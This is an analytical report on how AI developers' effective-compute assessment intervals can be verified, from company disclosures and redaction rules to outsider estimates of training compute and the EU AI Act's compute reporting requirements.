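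Anthropic wrote in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, dated 30 June 2026, that the model "does not advance our capability frontier" compared with the company's larger models. It made a similar argument for Claude Sonnet 5.5 in its Transparency Hub, a public collection of model summaries. Anthropic (2026) reported there that Sonnet 5.5 scored 167.93 on its capability index, which combines many tests into one number, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 169.12. Because Opus 5.5 had not reached the company's higher danger thresholds, Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 5.5 had not either.

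Outsiders can check a capability ranking more easily than a multiple of effective compute. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5 are both public, so anyone can test which does better without knowing how much compute went into either. The conclusion still depends on the assessment of the stronger model, and an overall ranking or single index can hide exceptions. Haiku 5.5 is less capable than Opus 5 on most tests, but Anthropic found that it did better on one part of a biology test, predicting the properties of RNA sequences. Haiku 5.5 struggled to use those predictions to design new sequences, so this exception may not matter much.

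The index also can't substitute for effective compute, because Anthropic's summary gives no rule for converting points into a multiple. A reader can't tell whether the 1.19-point gap between Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 means 1.1x or 3x. The descriptions of training don't help either. Anthropic wrote almost the same two sentences for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, about pretraining on "large, diverse datasets" followed by "substantial post-training". It gave release dates to the nearest month.

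### What Anthropic may leave out

The company's Risk Reports are a more promising place to look, since Anthropic has to explain in them how it reached its conclusions. But Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) allows it to redact material from the public version to comply with the law or to protect intellectual property, public safety or privacy, and the list isn't exhaustive. Intellectual property expressly includes "technical details of our models and training methodologies", which easily covers training compute and the experiments behind a multiplier.

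Anthropic must disclose that each redaction exists, and it aims to give a brief reason, though it warns that the reason will often be "very high-level". Disclosure is useful because a reader who sees a marked gap in an argument about the pace of progress knows that evidence is missing and can ask an outside reviewer about it.

But the rule applies only to material that was originally in the report. The policy requires Anthropic to describe threats, safeguards, overall risk and evidence about what its models can do, but doesn't mention training compute. If the drafters never include a compute figure, there is no redaction to disclose. Outside reviewers can see more than the public, but they may not publish confidential details such as a model's "architecture, cost, or size". A reviewer could therefore report that Anthropic's reasoning about compute was sound without giving readers a figure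 to check.

### The case for secrecy

Developers have good reasons, including commercial ones, to withhold some of this. Suppose a company announces that its new model has 3.5x the effective compute of the baseline and took 1.75x the training compute. Anyone can divide the first number by the second and learn that the company's methods have become twice as efficient. A rival about to buy twice as many chips now knows that a cheaper route exists and roughly how much it is worth, which the company may have spent a year and a great deal of money finding out.

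There is also a serious safety argument against publishing the figures. If the rival takes fewer precautions, publishing them speeds up the developer that worries people most. The safety framework would then have helped cause the kind of race it was meant to make less dangerous. The company also may not be free to publish. Anthropic mentions export controls, national security restrictions and contracts with third parties as reasons for redaction, and a supplier of chips or computing capacity could well insist on confidentiality.

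A published K could also mislead readers, because companies may measure it differently. If one company announced 3.8x and another 2.5x, readers would probably conclude that the second was further from its limit, when it might only have chosen easier tests. The company with the more cautious method would then look worse. A company that disclosed alone would bear all the disadvantages of disclosure, while its rivals read its figures and published nothing.

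These arguments are strongest for training compute and the multiplier, but weak for the other things an outsider needs. A rival would learn almost nothing from the baseline's name, which Anthropic gave in two of its three claims. The date an assessment ended is no more sensitive. A company could also publish K without the compute ratio, or a range such as "between 2x and 3x", and state that it had fixed its method in advance. This would give away little about a model already on sale, because rivals can test the model themselves. For a model the company uses only internally, however, K would reveal progress that competitors could not otherwise measure.

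### Whether an unchecked promise binds

If developers keep the decisive figures private, it is tempting to conclude that the interval never constrained them at all. The argument runs as follows:

1. A promise binds a company only if someone able to impose a cost on it can detect a breach.
2. Outsiders cannot detect a breach of a compute-based interval.
3. So the interval does not bind.

The conclusion doesn't follow as it stands, because the first premise is about anyone and the second is only about outsiders. The argument is missing the premise that nobody inside the company can both notice a breach and impose consequences for it. Anthropic's current policy has no interval, but its governance rules give a fair idea of how much internal protection such a promise could have.

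Employees are most likely to notice a problem. Some run the training and others run the tests, although few may know the compute, the scores and the baseline's history together. Anthropic promises to share unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees. Staff can report a suspected breach anonymously, either to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who doesn't report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, the possible recipients must include a board member. Anthropic must investigate promptly and protect whoever reported it from retaliation. In a March 2026 revision, Anthropic also gave employees an informal way to ask whether something might be a violation.

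All of this makes a breach riskier for the managers responsible, but it doesn't ensure that the public hears about one. Anthropic must tell its board promptly if a report is substantiated and involves a material safety risk, but it only "may" tell the public. A missed assessment of a model that later turned out to be harmless might not count as a material risk. Anthropic also promises that non-disparagement clauses won't stop employees from raising safety concerns in public. That promise doesn't mention confidentiality agreements, so an employee could say that the company had missed an assessment but might not be allowed to publish the figures that proved it.

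The board can discipline or replace the executives, but its ability to detect violations depends largely on what they tell it. Under version 3.4 of the policy, the board receives Risk Reports and quarterly updates on reports of noncompliance, while the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the directors, gets regular briefings on training and capability tests. Roughly once a year, Anthropic must also commission a third party to check that it has followed the policy's main procedures. A board that asked for K and the date of the last assessment could enforce an interval quite well. But the directors are also responsible for the company's commercial success, and they can release the company from a promise by approving a change to the policy.

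Concern for its reputation can deter a company from skipping a promised assessment only if the public might find out. Let p be the chance that the public finds out, L the company's loss if it does, and B the benefit of skipping the assessment. A company that cares only about money has reason to comply if p × L is greater than B, so even a small chance of exposure can be enough when the loss would be large. Suppose that skipping an assessment brings in $50 million by getting a product out a month early, and that exposure would cost $2 billion in lost customers, staff and trust, or in legal penalties for false statements. A 5% chance of exposure would then deter the company, because the expected loss is $100 million.

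L is the weak point. If a leaked document showed K at 4.3, the company could reply that another reasonable exponent gave 3.4. Few customers would leave over a dispute about curve fitting. The freedom to choose a method therefore protects a company even after a leak, and it weakens the interval more than secrecy alone would.

The opening premise is also too strong as a claim about how companies behave. In 2024, Anthropic announced that it had exceeded a time limit by three days, although no outsider could have checked. It then publicly changed the rule, and in 2026 it publicly removed the interval altogether. A company that felt free to ignore the promise would have had little reason to do this. This is evidence that the commitment constrained its staff, but it comes from a small, low-stakes breach. Nobody can tell from public information whether the company would have disclosed a large one,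 and a breach it kept quiet about would not appear in the record.

Outsiders mostly cannot check whether a model has crossed an effective-compute threshold, though a large breach would be easier to spot than a small one. If a company claimed that a model was below a 4x threshold but its scores had leapt on every public test, outside researchers would object within days, even without a compute figure. They would have much less evidence to challenge a developer that reported a 4.5x model as 3.8x. If the company kept the model internal, they would have no scores to examine.

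## How well outsiders can estimate the figures themselves

Outsiders without access to a developer's records can still try to estimate the missing numbers from public information about chips, electricity use, model sizes and test scores. Much of this work comes from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute. Its public database, described in Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, covered more than 3,700 models in November 2026. Such estimates show long trends well, because an error of 2x hardly matters when compute grows a thousandfold. The same error matters much more when checking a 4x interval. That check requires two compute figures and an algorithmic multiplier, and an error in any of the three carries straight through to K.

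### Counting from the hardware

One way to count training compute is to multiply four numbers:

training compute = chips × time × peak speed × utilization

Peak speed is the manufacturer's figure for how many operations the chip can perform per second. Utilization is the share of that speed the training run achieves. It is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other.

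Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the methods behind the database, works through the example of ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI published in 2020. OpenAI reported about 2,500 V100-days, equivalent to 2,500 Nvidia V100 chips running for one day. A V100 has a peak speed of 1.25 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, and a day has 86,400 seconds. At 30% utilization, the total is therefore 2,500 × 86,400 × 1.25 × 10¹⁴ × 0.3, or 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

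Two of those inputs are assumptions. OpenAI didn't give the utilization, and Epoch AI puts the typical range for large runs at 30% to 50%. Reported rates vary more widely, and Epoch's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* lists figures from 25% for GPT-3 to 56.5% for Google's LaMDA. OpenAI also didn't say how precisely the chips stored each number, and chips run faster at lower precision. For MedBERT, a medical language model, Epoch thinks that not knowing the precision could by itself change the compute estimate by a factor of four.

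With a leading commercial model, outsiders usually don't know the number of chips or the length of the run either. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on an AI policy news site, cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 has a peak speed of about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so 30% to 50% utilization gives between 1.8 × 10²⁵ and 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This range reflects only doubt about utilization and a few days of running time, and all of it would be wrong if the leak were wrong about the chips. Epoch puts its own GPT-4 estimate in its least certain category, with a 90% interval reaching 31x in either direction, because the inputs are secondhand.

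### Counting from the model

The other way is to count the operations that the model itself requires. For each token (a word or part of a word), a language model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training then works backward through the network to adjust the parameters, which takes about four more. For a dense model, one that uses all its parameters on every token, this gives

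training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, counting repeats. A dense model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 4 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Epoch prefers this method when it has the inputs, because it doesn't require guessing utilization. The European Commission accepts both methods from developers. The formula is a good approximation. The original 2017 transformer had 213 million parameters and processed about 7.5 billion tokens, so the formula gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, while Epoch's layer-by-layer count gives 7.0 × 10¹⁸. Nearly all the difference comes from the tables that turn words into numbers, which hold many parameters but require no arithmetic. In a large modern model, these tables hold a tiny share of the parameters.

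Much larger errors come from using the wrong parameter count, N. If a mixture-of-experts model has 600 billion parameters but uses only 40 billion on each token, putting the full number into the formula overstates training compute 15-fold. The formula also leaves out post-training compute unless someone adds it separately.

Outsiders can use this method on many open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and count. The developers of the leading closed models seldom publish N or D. Prices offer a clue to N, because a larger model costs more to run. OpenAI charged 10 to 15 times as much per token for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4o, and Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* says the higher price probably reflects the model's size. But a price also includes whatever profit the company thinks it can get, so nobody could use it to tell a 3x difference in size from a 5x one.

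### Working back from test scores

If both counts fail, Epoch estimates compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve of score against compute using models whose training compute is known, then finds the compute at which the curve reaches the score of the model being estimated. Averaging over many benchmarks and fitting the curve only to models with similarly efficient methods both improve the estimate. For the leading models of 2024, Epoch fitted the curve only to models at least about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family.

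Inferring compute from benchmark scores works only if models with equal scores used roughly equal compute, and often they didn't. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. On one benchmark, after they allowed for release period and developer, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were still 41x as compute-efficient as those at the 10th. On a mathematics benchmark the gap was 186x. If the spread on the first benchmark is symmetrical, an outsider who inferred compute from its scores alone would be wrong by more than 6x for about one model in five.

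Outsiders can use benchmark scores to set a minimum for a model's pretraining compute with more confidence than they can estimate the figure itself. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated how high the best models score at each level of pretraining compute. They fitted this upper boundary to older models and tested it on newer ones, and it held almost exactly on four of six benchmarks. A model that scores above the boundary for 10²⁵ FLOP therefore probably used more than that. The minimum is less reliable in mathematics, where the boundary kept rising.

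Compute figures inferred from scores can also mislead anyone checking an interval. Such a figure is the compute a typical model would have needed to score as well, so it already includes the benefit of the model's better methods. Multiplying it by an algorithmic multiplier would count those methods twice. Epoch warns against a similar circularity and excludes these estimates when it studies how scores depend on compute.

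It makes more sense to use the scores to estimate K directly, as in the performance form of effective compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, written by researchers at Epoch and Google DeepMind, supplies what is needed. They combined results from 38 benchmarks into one capability score for each of 179 models, and measured how fast that score rose with compute within three generations of Llama models. If k is the rise for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute, then

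K = exp((new model's score − baseline's score) / k)

The values of k for the three Llama generations were 0.20, 0.18 and 0.12, with an average of 0.168. The table applies the highest, average and lowest values to the published scores.

| Baseline and new model | Gap in score | K if k = 0.20 | K if k = 0.168 | K if k = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 0.14 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
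| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) to its October upgrade | 0.16 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus to the October upgrade | 0.30 | 4.5 | 6.0 | 12 |
| GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 | 0.56 | 16 | 28 | 106 |

These figures favour Anthropic's June 2024 claim that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was below 4x. They also agree with the rougher estimate from Anthropic's published scores that the October upgrade was below 4x compared with the June model, but not compared with Claude 3 Opus. This is moderate evidence at best, because the slopes come from Meta's methods rather than Anthropic's, the benchmarks test general ability rather than dangerous skills, and the scores include post-training gains.

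### What Epoch has estimated

Epoch sorts its estimates into three grades, each with a 90% interval. "Confident" means within a factor of 3, "Likely" within a factor of 10 and "Speculative" within a factor of 31. Even for a "Confident" estimate, the top of the range is nine times the bottom. That range is adequate for a chart of seventy years of AI, but much too wide to show whether one model has four times the effective compute of another.

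For models released in 2025, Epoch AI's estimates range from fairly precise to very loose. It estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, an open-weight Chinese model. In September 2026, it still listed Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho's February 2026 review for Epoch, puts GPT-5 at around a fifth of that, or about 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch has also said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3 probably took less than three times as much training compute as GPT-4.

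Epoch's description of Grok 4 covers only known training runs. Epoch also finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year, so a larger run may well have taken place by September 2026 without leaving enough evidence for an estimate. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, May 2026) acknowledges in a footnote that data on closed frontier models is limited beyond early 2025. Anyone checking a leading closed model from 2026 is therefore unlikely to find a dependable estimate of its training compute unless the developer has disclosed something.

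### Why a later model may have used less

Outsiders can't reliably fill such gaps by assuming that each new model took more compute than the last. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely took less than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. Training compute had previously risen about 100-fold with each whole-numbered generation of GPT, and GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP to continue that pattern.

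The explanation is that post-training had become better value for money. Until about September 2024, most developers used around 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. The move to reasoning models changed that by cutting the pretraining needed roughly tenfold. In Epoch's illustration, a model that once took $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training would now take $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training. OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more time and more experiments while its rivals were gaining customers, so it used a smaller model.

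An outsider who judged the size of OpenAI's final training run by the company's spending would have thought it was growing when it was shrinking. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Raw training compute was also a poor guide to capability. GPT-5 scored so far above GPT-4.5 that K is between 16 and 106 in the table, although some of that gain came from letting the model think for longer when answering.

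### What company totals can show

Epoch AI knows more about companies than about individual models. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates how much computing capacity five leading developers were using at the end of 2025. It measures capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. The estimate is highest for OpenAI, at 1.74 million (90% interval 1.25 to 2.19 million), and is 1.19 million for Anthropic (0.84 to 1.72 million).

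Epoch based the OpenAI figure on the company's disclosure that its data centers had 1.9 gigawatts of power, which Epoch converted into a number of chips. The evidence for Anthropic is less direct and partly inconsistent. An internal OpenAI memo put Anthropic's power capacity at about 70% of OpenAI's, but Anthropic's reported cloud computing bill was just over 40% of OpenAI's. Epoch suggests this may be because Anthropic added much of its capacity late in the year.

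Even a perfect estimate of a company's total compute wouldn't show the size of one training run, because the total also includes research experiments and serving users. In 2025, OpenAI used about half its compute to serve users and about half for research and development. In 2024, most of its research and development compute went to experiments rather than final training runs, and Epoch sees the same pattern at other companies.

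A developer's total computing capacity can rule out only extreme claims about the size of a run. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at peak, so at 40% utilization, Anthropic's 1.19 million H100-equivalents could have produced roughly 3.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would have taken less than 3% of that, and a run four times as large about 11%. But a run of 10²⁸ FLOP would have occupied the whole fleet for eight months and left nothing for customers.

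Newer figures have the same limitation. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that its compute spending is growing fourfold a year. Nobody can tell from these figures whether Anthropic's next model will use twice as much training compute as its predecessor or half as much.

### How fast algorithms improve

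Even an outsider who knew both compute figures would need the algorithmic multiplier. Without the developer's experiments, outsiders usually substitute a yearly rate of algorithmic progress for the whole field.

| Estimate | Period and kind of progress | Gain per year | Stated range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2012–2023, pretraining | about 3x | about 1.8x to 6.3x |
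| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Recent leading models, mostly pretraining | about 6x | 1x to 50x |
| MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) | 2023–2025, catching up with existing models | 16x to 60x | 2x to 200x (author's overall view) |

The 3x figure comes from a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and its training data. *Algorithmic progress in language models* adds terms that make each parameter and each token worth more every year, as if the developer had used a larger model and more data. It then finds the rate of increase that best fits published models. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the 231 models imply that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which is a gain of 2.7x a year. This figure is historical, since the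 data stop in 2023, and it covers only pretraining. The interval may also be too narrow. Ho, who led the study, reports in his 2026 review that updated data widened it to between 1.5x and 64x.

The 6x figure uses the same Llama slopes as the table of K values. The researchers use the slope to estimate how much of a rise in capability scores extra compute would explain, and they count the rest as algorithmic progress. The result depends heavily on which Llama generation the slope comes from. Llama 2 gives about 4x a year and Llama 3.1 about 20x. The researchers were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no good reason to leave it out.

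The highest figures come from a researcher at MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who asked how quickly the compute others need to match an existing level of capability falls. For each of several capability scores, he took the models that reached it with the least compute, drew a line through their compute over time, and measured how steeply it fell. The median line gave 16x a year, and a weighted average gave about 60x. The individual lines ranged from about 2x to 30,000x, and several were based on only two or three models.

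A commenter on the full version, *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, argued that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, caused the high result. The author removed both and still got 44x and 16x, and the commenter withdrew the claim. But the commenter's doubts about reliability are still reasonable, because a method that produces both 2x and 30,000x from the same data can't estimate a rate precisely. The author agreed that the exact number shouldn't be trusted and settled on about 20x with a wide range.

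For an interval, the relevant quantity is usually how far better methods have carried a new leading model beyond the baseline. Catch-up progress is a poor measure of this because it includes the savings from copying a stronger model's outputs and from knowing that a result is possible. The slower estimates come closer, though they leave out much of the gain from post-training. Ho's own guess, which includes post-training, is about 10x a year, with an 80% range of 2x to 50x. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about 4x in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

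Even an exact average for the field might be badly wrong for one developer. Ho admits that his 2024 study assumed all companies had equally good methods at any given time, and calls this "clearly false". Mertens and colleagues estimated that Microsoft got about 60 times as much performance from its compute as small developers did, while DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much. Microsoft's models in the data may have been unusually small and specialized, but an average for the field wouldn't show such differences.

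Progress at one company also comes in jumps. If GPT-5 took half the compute of GPT-4.5 and K was 28, the multiplier was 56 after six months. Steady growth of 6x a year would have produced a multiplier of 2.4 in that time.

### How the errors combine

Suppose an outsider estimates that a new model took twice the training compute of its baseline, and that the estimate for each model is uncertain by a factor of 2. If the errors are independent and log-normal (normally distributed on a logarithmic scale), their squares add on that scale, so the ratio is uncertain by a factor of 2^√2, or about 2.67. Its range is then about 0.75 (2 / 2.67) to 5.3 (2 × 2.67), so the new model may have used less compute than the baseline or more than five times as much.

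Few estimates for closed models are as good as that. The next table repeats the calculation with Epoch's three grades.

| Uncertainty of each compute estimate | Range of the ratio when the central value is 2 |
|---|---|
| 2x | 0.75 to 5.3 |
| 3x ("Confident") | 0.42 to 9.5 |
| 10x ("Likely") | 0.08 to 52 |
| 31x ("Speculative") | 0.02 to 260 |

These ranges are too wide if the two estimates share the same mistake. If both models ran on the same chips in the same data center, and the outsider assumed 30% utilization when the true figure was 45% for both, the error would cancel in the ratio between the estimates. An outsider should therefore estimate the ratio directly where possible, by working out how many times more chips the company used for one model than for the other, and how many times longer it ran them.

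Suppose the ratio is exactly 2 and only the rate of algorithmic progress is uncertain. If the new model came eight months after the baseline, the multiplier is the yearly rate raised to the power of two-thirds.

| Yearly rate | Multiplier after eight months | K |
|---|---|---|
| 3x | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 6x | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| 16x | 6.3 | 12.7 |

All three are above 4, but at 3x the model would have been just under the limit if it had been released three weeks earlier. Across the *Rosetta Stone* range, K would go from 2, with no algorithmic progress, to 27, with progress of 50x a year.

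In practice an outsider faces both kinds of uncertainty at once. At the 6x rate, the eight-month multiplier is 3.3. If that multiplier is uncertain by a factor of 3, and each of the two compute estimates by a factor of 2, the central K is 6.6 and the range is about 1.5 to 29. If these are all 90% intervals, there is about a 70% chance that the model has passed 4x. That would justify asking the developer a question, but not accusing it of missing an assessment.

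The calculation also assumes that the multiplier and the compute ratio are independent, but they may not be. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports that Gundlach and colleagues accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, and that all but about 2.6x of it came from changes that help more as compute grows. If that holds for leading models, a company that keeps its compute flat gains much less in eight months than the yearly rates suggest, and a company that scales up quickly gains more.

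### When an outside estimate is enough

With uncertainty of that size, an outsider could be 95% sure that the true value of K was over the limit of 4 only if the central estimate were above about 17, and 95% sure that it was under the limit only if the estimate were below about 0.9. GPT-5's central estimate relative to GPT-4.5 was 28, and even the slope that gave the smallest gap put it at 16. If OpenAI had claimed that GPT-5 was within 4x of GPT-4.5 on general abilities, outsiders would have had good grounds to disbelieve it without knowing the training compute of either model.

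Partial disclosure can narrow the question a great deal, but it is more useful for showing that a model has passed the limit than that it hasn't. If a company publishes only that its new model took five times the baseline's training compute, then K is at least 5 unless the company's methods have got worse, and the model has passed a 4x interval whatever the multiplier is. OpenAI came close to such a disclosure with GPT-4.5. Lockwood quotes its chief system architect as saying that the team was "aiming for another 10x jump" after GPT-4. If he meant training compute and the team achieved it, GPT-4.5 was at least 10x above GPT-4 in effective compute.

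A published ratio of 2 would settle much less. With the eight-month multiplier still uncertain by a factor of 3, K could be anywhere from 2.2 to 20. To show that a model is below the limit, an outsider needs reason to think the multiplier is small, such as a short gap between releases. Claude Opus 4.1 came out about three months after Claude Opus 4. If Anthropic had said that the two took about the same training compute, even progress at 60x a year would have put K at only 2.8. That wouldn't have been proof, because one company can outpace the field for three months, but the test scores barely changed, which also suggested a small K.

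## What the EU AI Office can demand

A regulator doesn't have to estimate a developer's training compute if it can order the developer to report it. The EU's AI Act of 2024 gives this power to the European Commission, the EU's executive, which exercises it through its AI Office. The rules cover any company in the world that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, meaning a model that can do many kinds of task, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers have had to follow them since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

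The Act does not mention effective compute. It sets a threshold in raw training compute and requires developers to test models and assess their risks, but it does not tie the interval between assessments to a model's progress. To check a claim such as "3.5x above the baseline", the Office would have to combine the figures that developers must report with others that it might be able to request.

### Notification and documentation

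The Commission presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is among the most advanced and carries "systemic risk", the AI Act's term for dangers that could affect the EU as a whole. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing that figure or learning that it will. If the developer doesn't, the Commission can still classify the model as carrying systemic risk and can fine the developer.

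The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) say that a notification should give the compute estimate in FLOP to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10²⁵, and describe how the developer arrived at it. The guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

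A developer running 10,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, passes the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP on the 29th day. Companies allocate chips well before a large run begins, so the Commission asks them to estimate the total in advance and to notify it then if the estimate exceeds the threshold.

These figures are much better than anything an outsider has. The Office should receive a figure from the developer for every leading model, and two such figures give the ratio C₁/C₀, whereas even Epoch AI's "Confident" estimates allow for an error of 3x. But a notification sent before training contains only a planned total, and the developer may later add a long stage of reinforcement learning. The Office may also have to wait for figures on older models, because developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were already on the EU market in August 2025 into line with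 the Act. Claude Opus 4, the baseline for Anthropic's claim of August 2025, came out in May 2025, so Anthropic may not have to document it until two years after the claim.

The Commission also draws the line between models differently than a safety framework does. It treats everything a developer does after a large pretraining run as part of the same model's lifecycle. If Anthropic built the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the original's pretraining, as seems probable, the Commission would regard the two as one model with one running total of compute. An official would need that total at two dates to find the ratio between them.

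Technical documentation fills some of these gaps. Under Article 53, developers must keep it up to date and give it to the AI Office on request, so it should contain the final compute total and any later additions. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the documentation covers the model's architecture, training process, data, computational resources and energy consumption. The duty also applies well below the systemic-risk threshold, to models trained with more than about 10²³ FLOP that can generate language, or images or video from text. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt unless the model carries systemic risk.

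The energy figure is a useful check on the computation figure. On the same chips, a run that took twice the stated computation would normally have used about twice the electricity, so a developer that understated one figure would have to understate the other to keep the two consistent.

### How the Commission counts compute

Under an annex to the guidelines, developers should generally include in the total all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities, but the exceptions matter a good deal for effective compute.

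| Computation | Should the developer count it? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating training data that isn't publicly accessible, including samples later thrown away | Yes |
| Training other models whose weights the developer merges into the new one | Yes |
| Generating training data that is publicly accessible | Not required |
| Training a larger model that the new one learns to imitate | Not required |
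| Training separate models that score the new model's answers | Not required |
| Evaluations and attempts to provoke dangerous behaviour | Not required |
| Exploratory research, including work that makes training more efficient | Not required |

The annex doesn't name reinforcement learning, but the text a model generates while learning by trial and error is training data that nobody else can access, and learning from it directly changes the model's parameters. Generating the text and learning from it should therefore both count. In the earlier example, K was 3.25 with pretraining alone and 5.2 with reinforcement learning included, so the Commission's rules would give 5.2.

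Distillation is still a gap. Suppose a developer trains a large model with 10²⁶ FLOP, uses 10²⁴ to generate data with it, and trains a small model on that data with 8 × 10²⁴. The small model's total is 9 × 10²⁴, just under the systemic-risk threshold, although it may have inherited much of the large one's capabilities. The Commission might decide that the small model is a version of the large one, since it lists distillation among the techniques that make it hard to distinguish one model from another, but the guidelines don't settle the question.

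The total excludes research compute, which is reasonable when measuring how much computation went into one model. For effective compute, however, this leaves out the experiments behind an algorithmic multiplier. If a developer halved the compute its next model needed, the Office would see only a smaller total.

Developers may estimate compute by any method, including those outsiders use to calculate it from chips or from parameters and tokens. The estimate must be, in the developer's "best judgement", accurate to within 30% of the reported figure, and the developer should document its method, assumptions and uncertainties.

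A ratio between two models contains two such errors. Suppose a developer reports 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP for a new model and 10²⁶ for its baseline. The new model's true total could be anywhere from 2.8 × 10²⁶ to 5.2 × 10²⁶, and the baseline's from 0.7 × 10²⁶ to 1.3 × 10²⁶. The reported ratio is 4, but the true ratio could be as low as

2.8 / 1.3 = 2.2

or as high as

5.2 / 0.7 = 7.4

These extremes occur only if the developer's estimates for the two models are off by the full 30% in opposite directions. If it used the same method and the same kind of records for both, most of the error would cancel. But the guidelines don't require this, so a developer could estimate the baseline's compute from the chips used and the new model's from its parameters.

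The same margin affects smaller ratios. If the reported ratio is 2 and the multiplier is exactly 1.5, then K is 3, with a possible range of 1.6 to 5.6. A developer could therefore meet the Commission's standard for both compute figures, report a K of 3, and still have passed 4x.

### Standard methods and the Joint Research Centre study

Industry has objected that there is no standard method for measuring training compute, which is true. The Frontier Model Forum's 5% allowance, the 20% that Erben and colleagues would leave untracked in their study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, and the Commission's own 30% margin cover different things, so ranking them by strictness takes some care.

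But the objection is a better reason to write a standard than to give up on measurement. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind evidently thought that a usable measurement was possible, because they set themselves intervals in effective compute, which is harder to measure than training compute. Erben and colleagues also call for standardised methods. Article 53 already allows the Commission to specify calculation methods in a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, to make developers' documentation "comparable and verifiable". Requiring developers to measure successive models in the same way would help more with measuring an interval than a tighter margin for each model would.

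Erben and colleagues also examine how a regulator might verify a figure after receiving it. They suggest, among other things, checking whether different methods of measurement agree. Suppose a developer reports 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, which implies 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. According to its logs, 16,000 chips ran for 60 days at 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second each, which implies 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The two figures are within 10% of each other. If the logs recorded 145 days instead, the total would be 8.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Office could ask whether the other 4.4 × 10²⁵ went to reinforcement learning, a failed run, a second model or something else.

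This check depends on the developer's own records, so it is best at catching mistakes. A developer trying to deceive the Office could adjust both sets of numbers. Erben and colleagues therefore also discuss protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large computing clusters, either of which might reveal a training run that the developer did not declare.

### The Code of Practice

Most leading developers show that they comply with the Act by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it that summer. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign. A developer that doesn't follow the Code has to show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

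The Safety and Security chapter resembles a developer's safety framework, and it requires signatories to write one, such as OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. In its framework, each signatory must describe and justify its "trigger points", the moments in a model's life when the signatory will run lighter evaluations such as automated tests. It can define them by time, training compute, stage of development or the number of people with access, among other things. The signatory must do a full assessment before the model goes on sale, and again if it has reason to believe its earlier conclusions about risk no longer hold.

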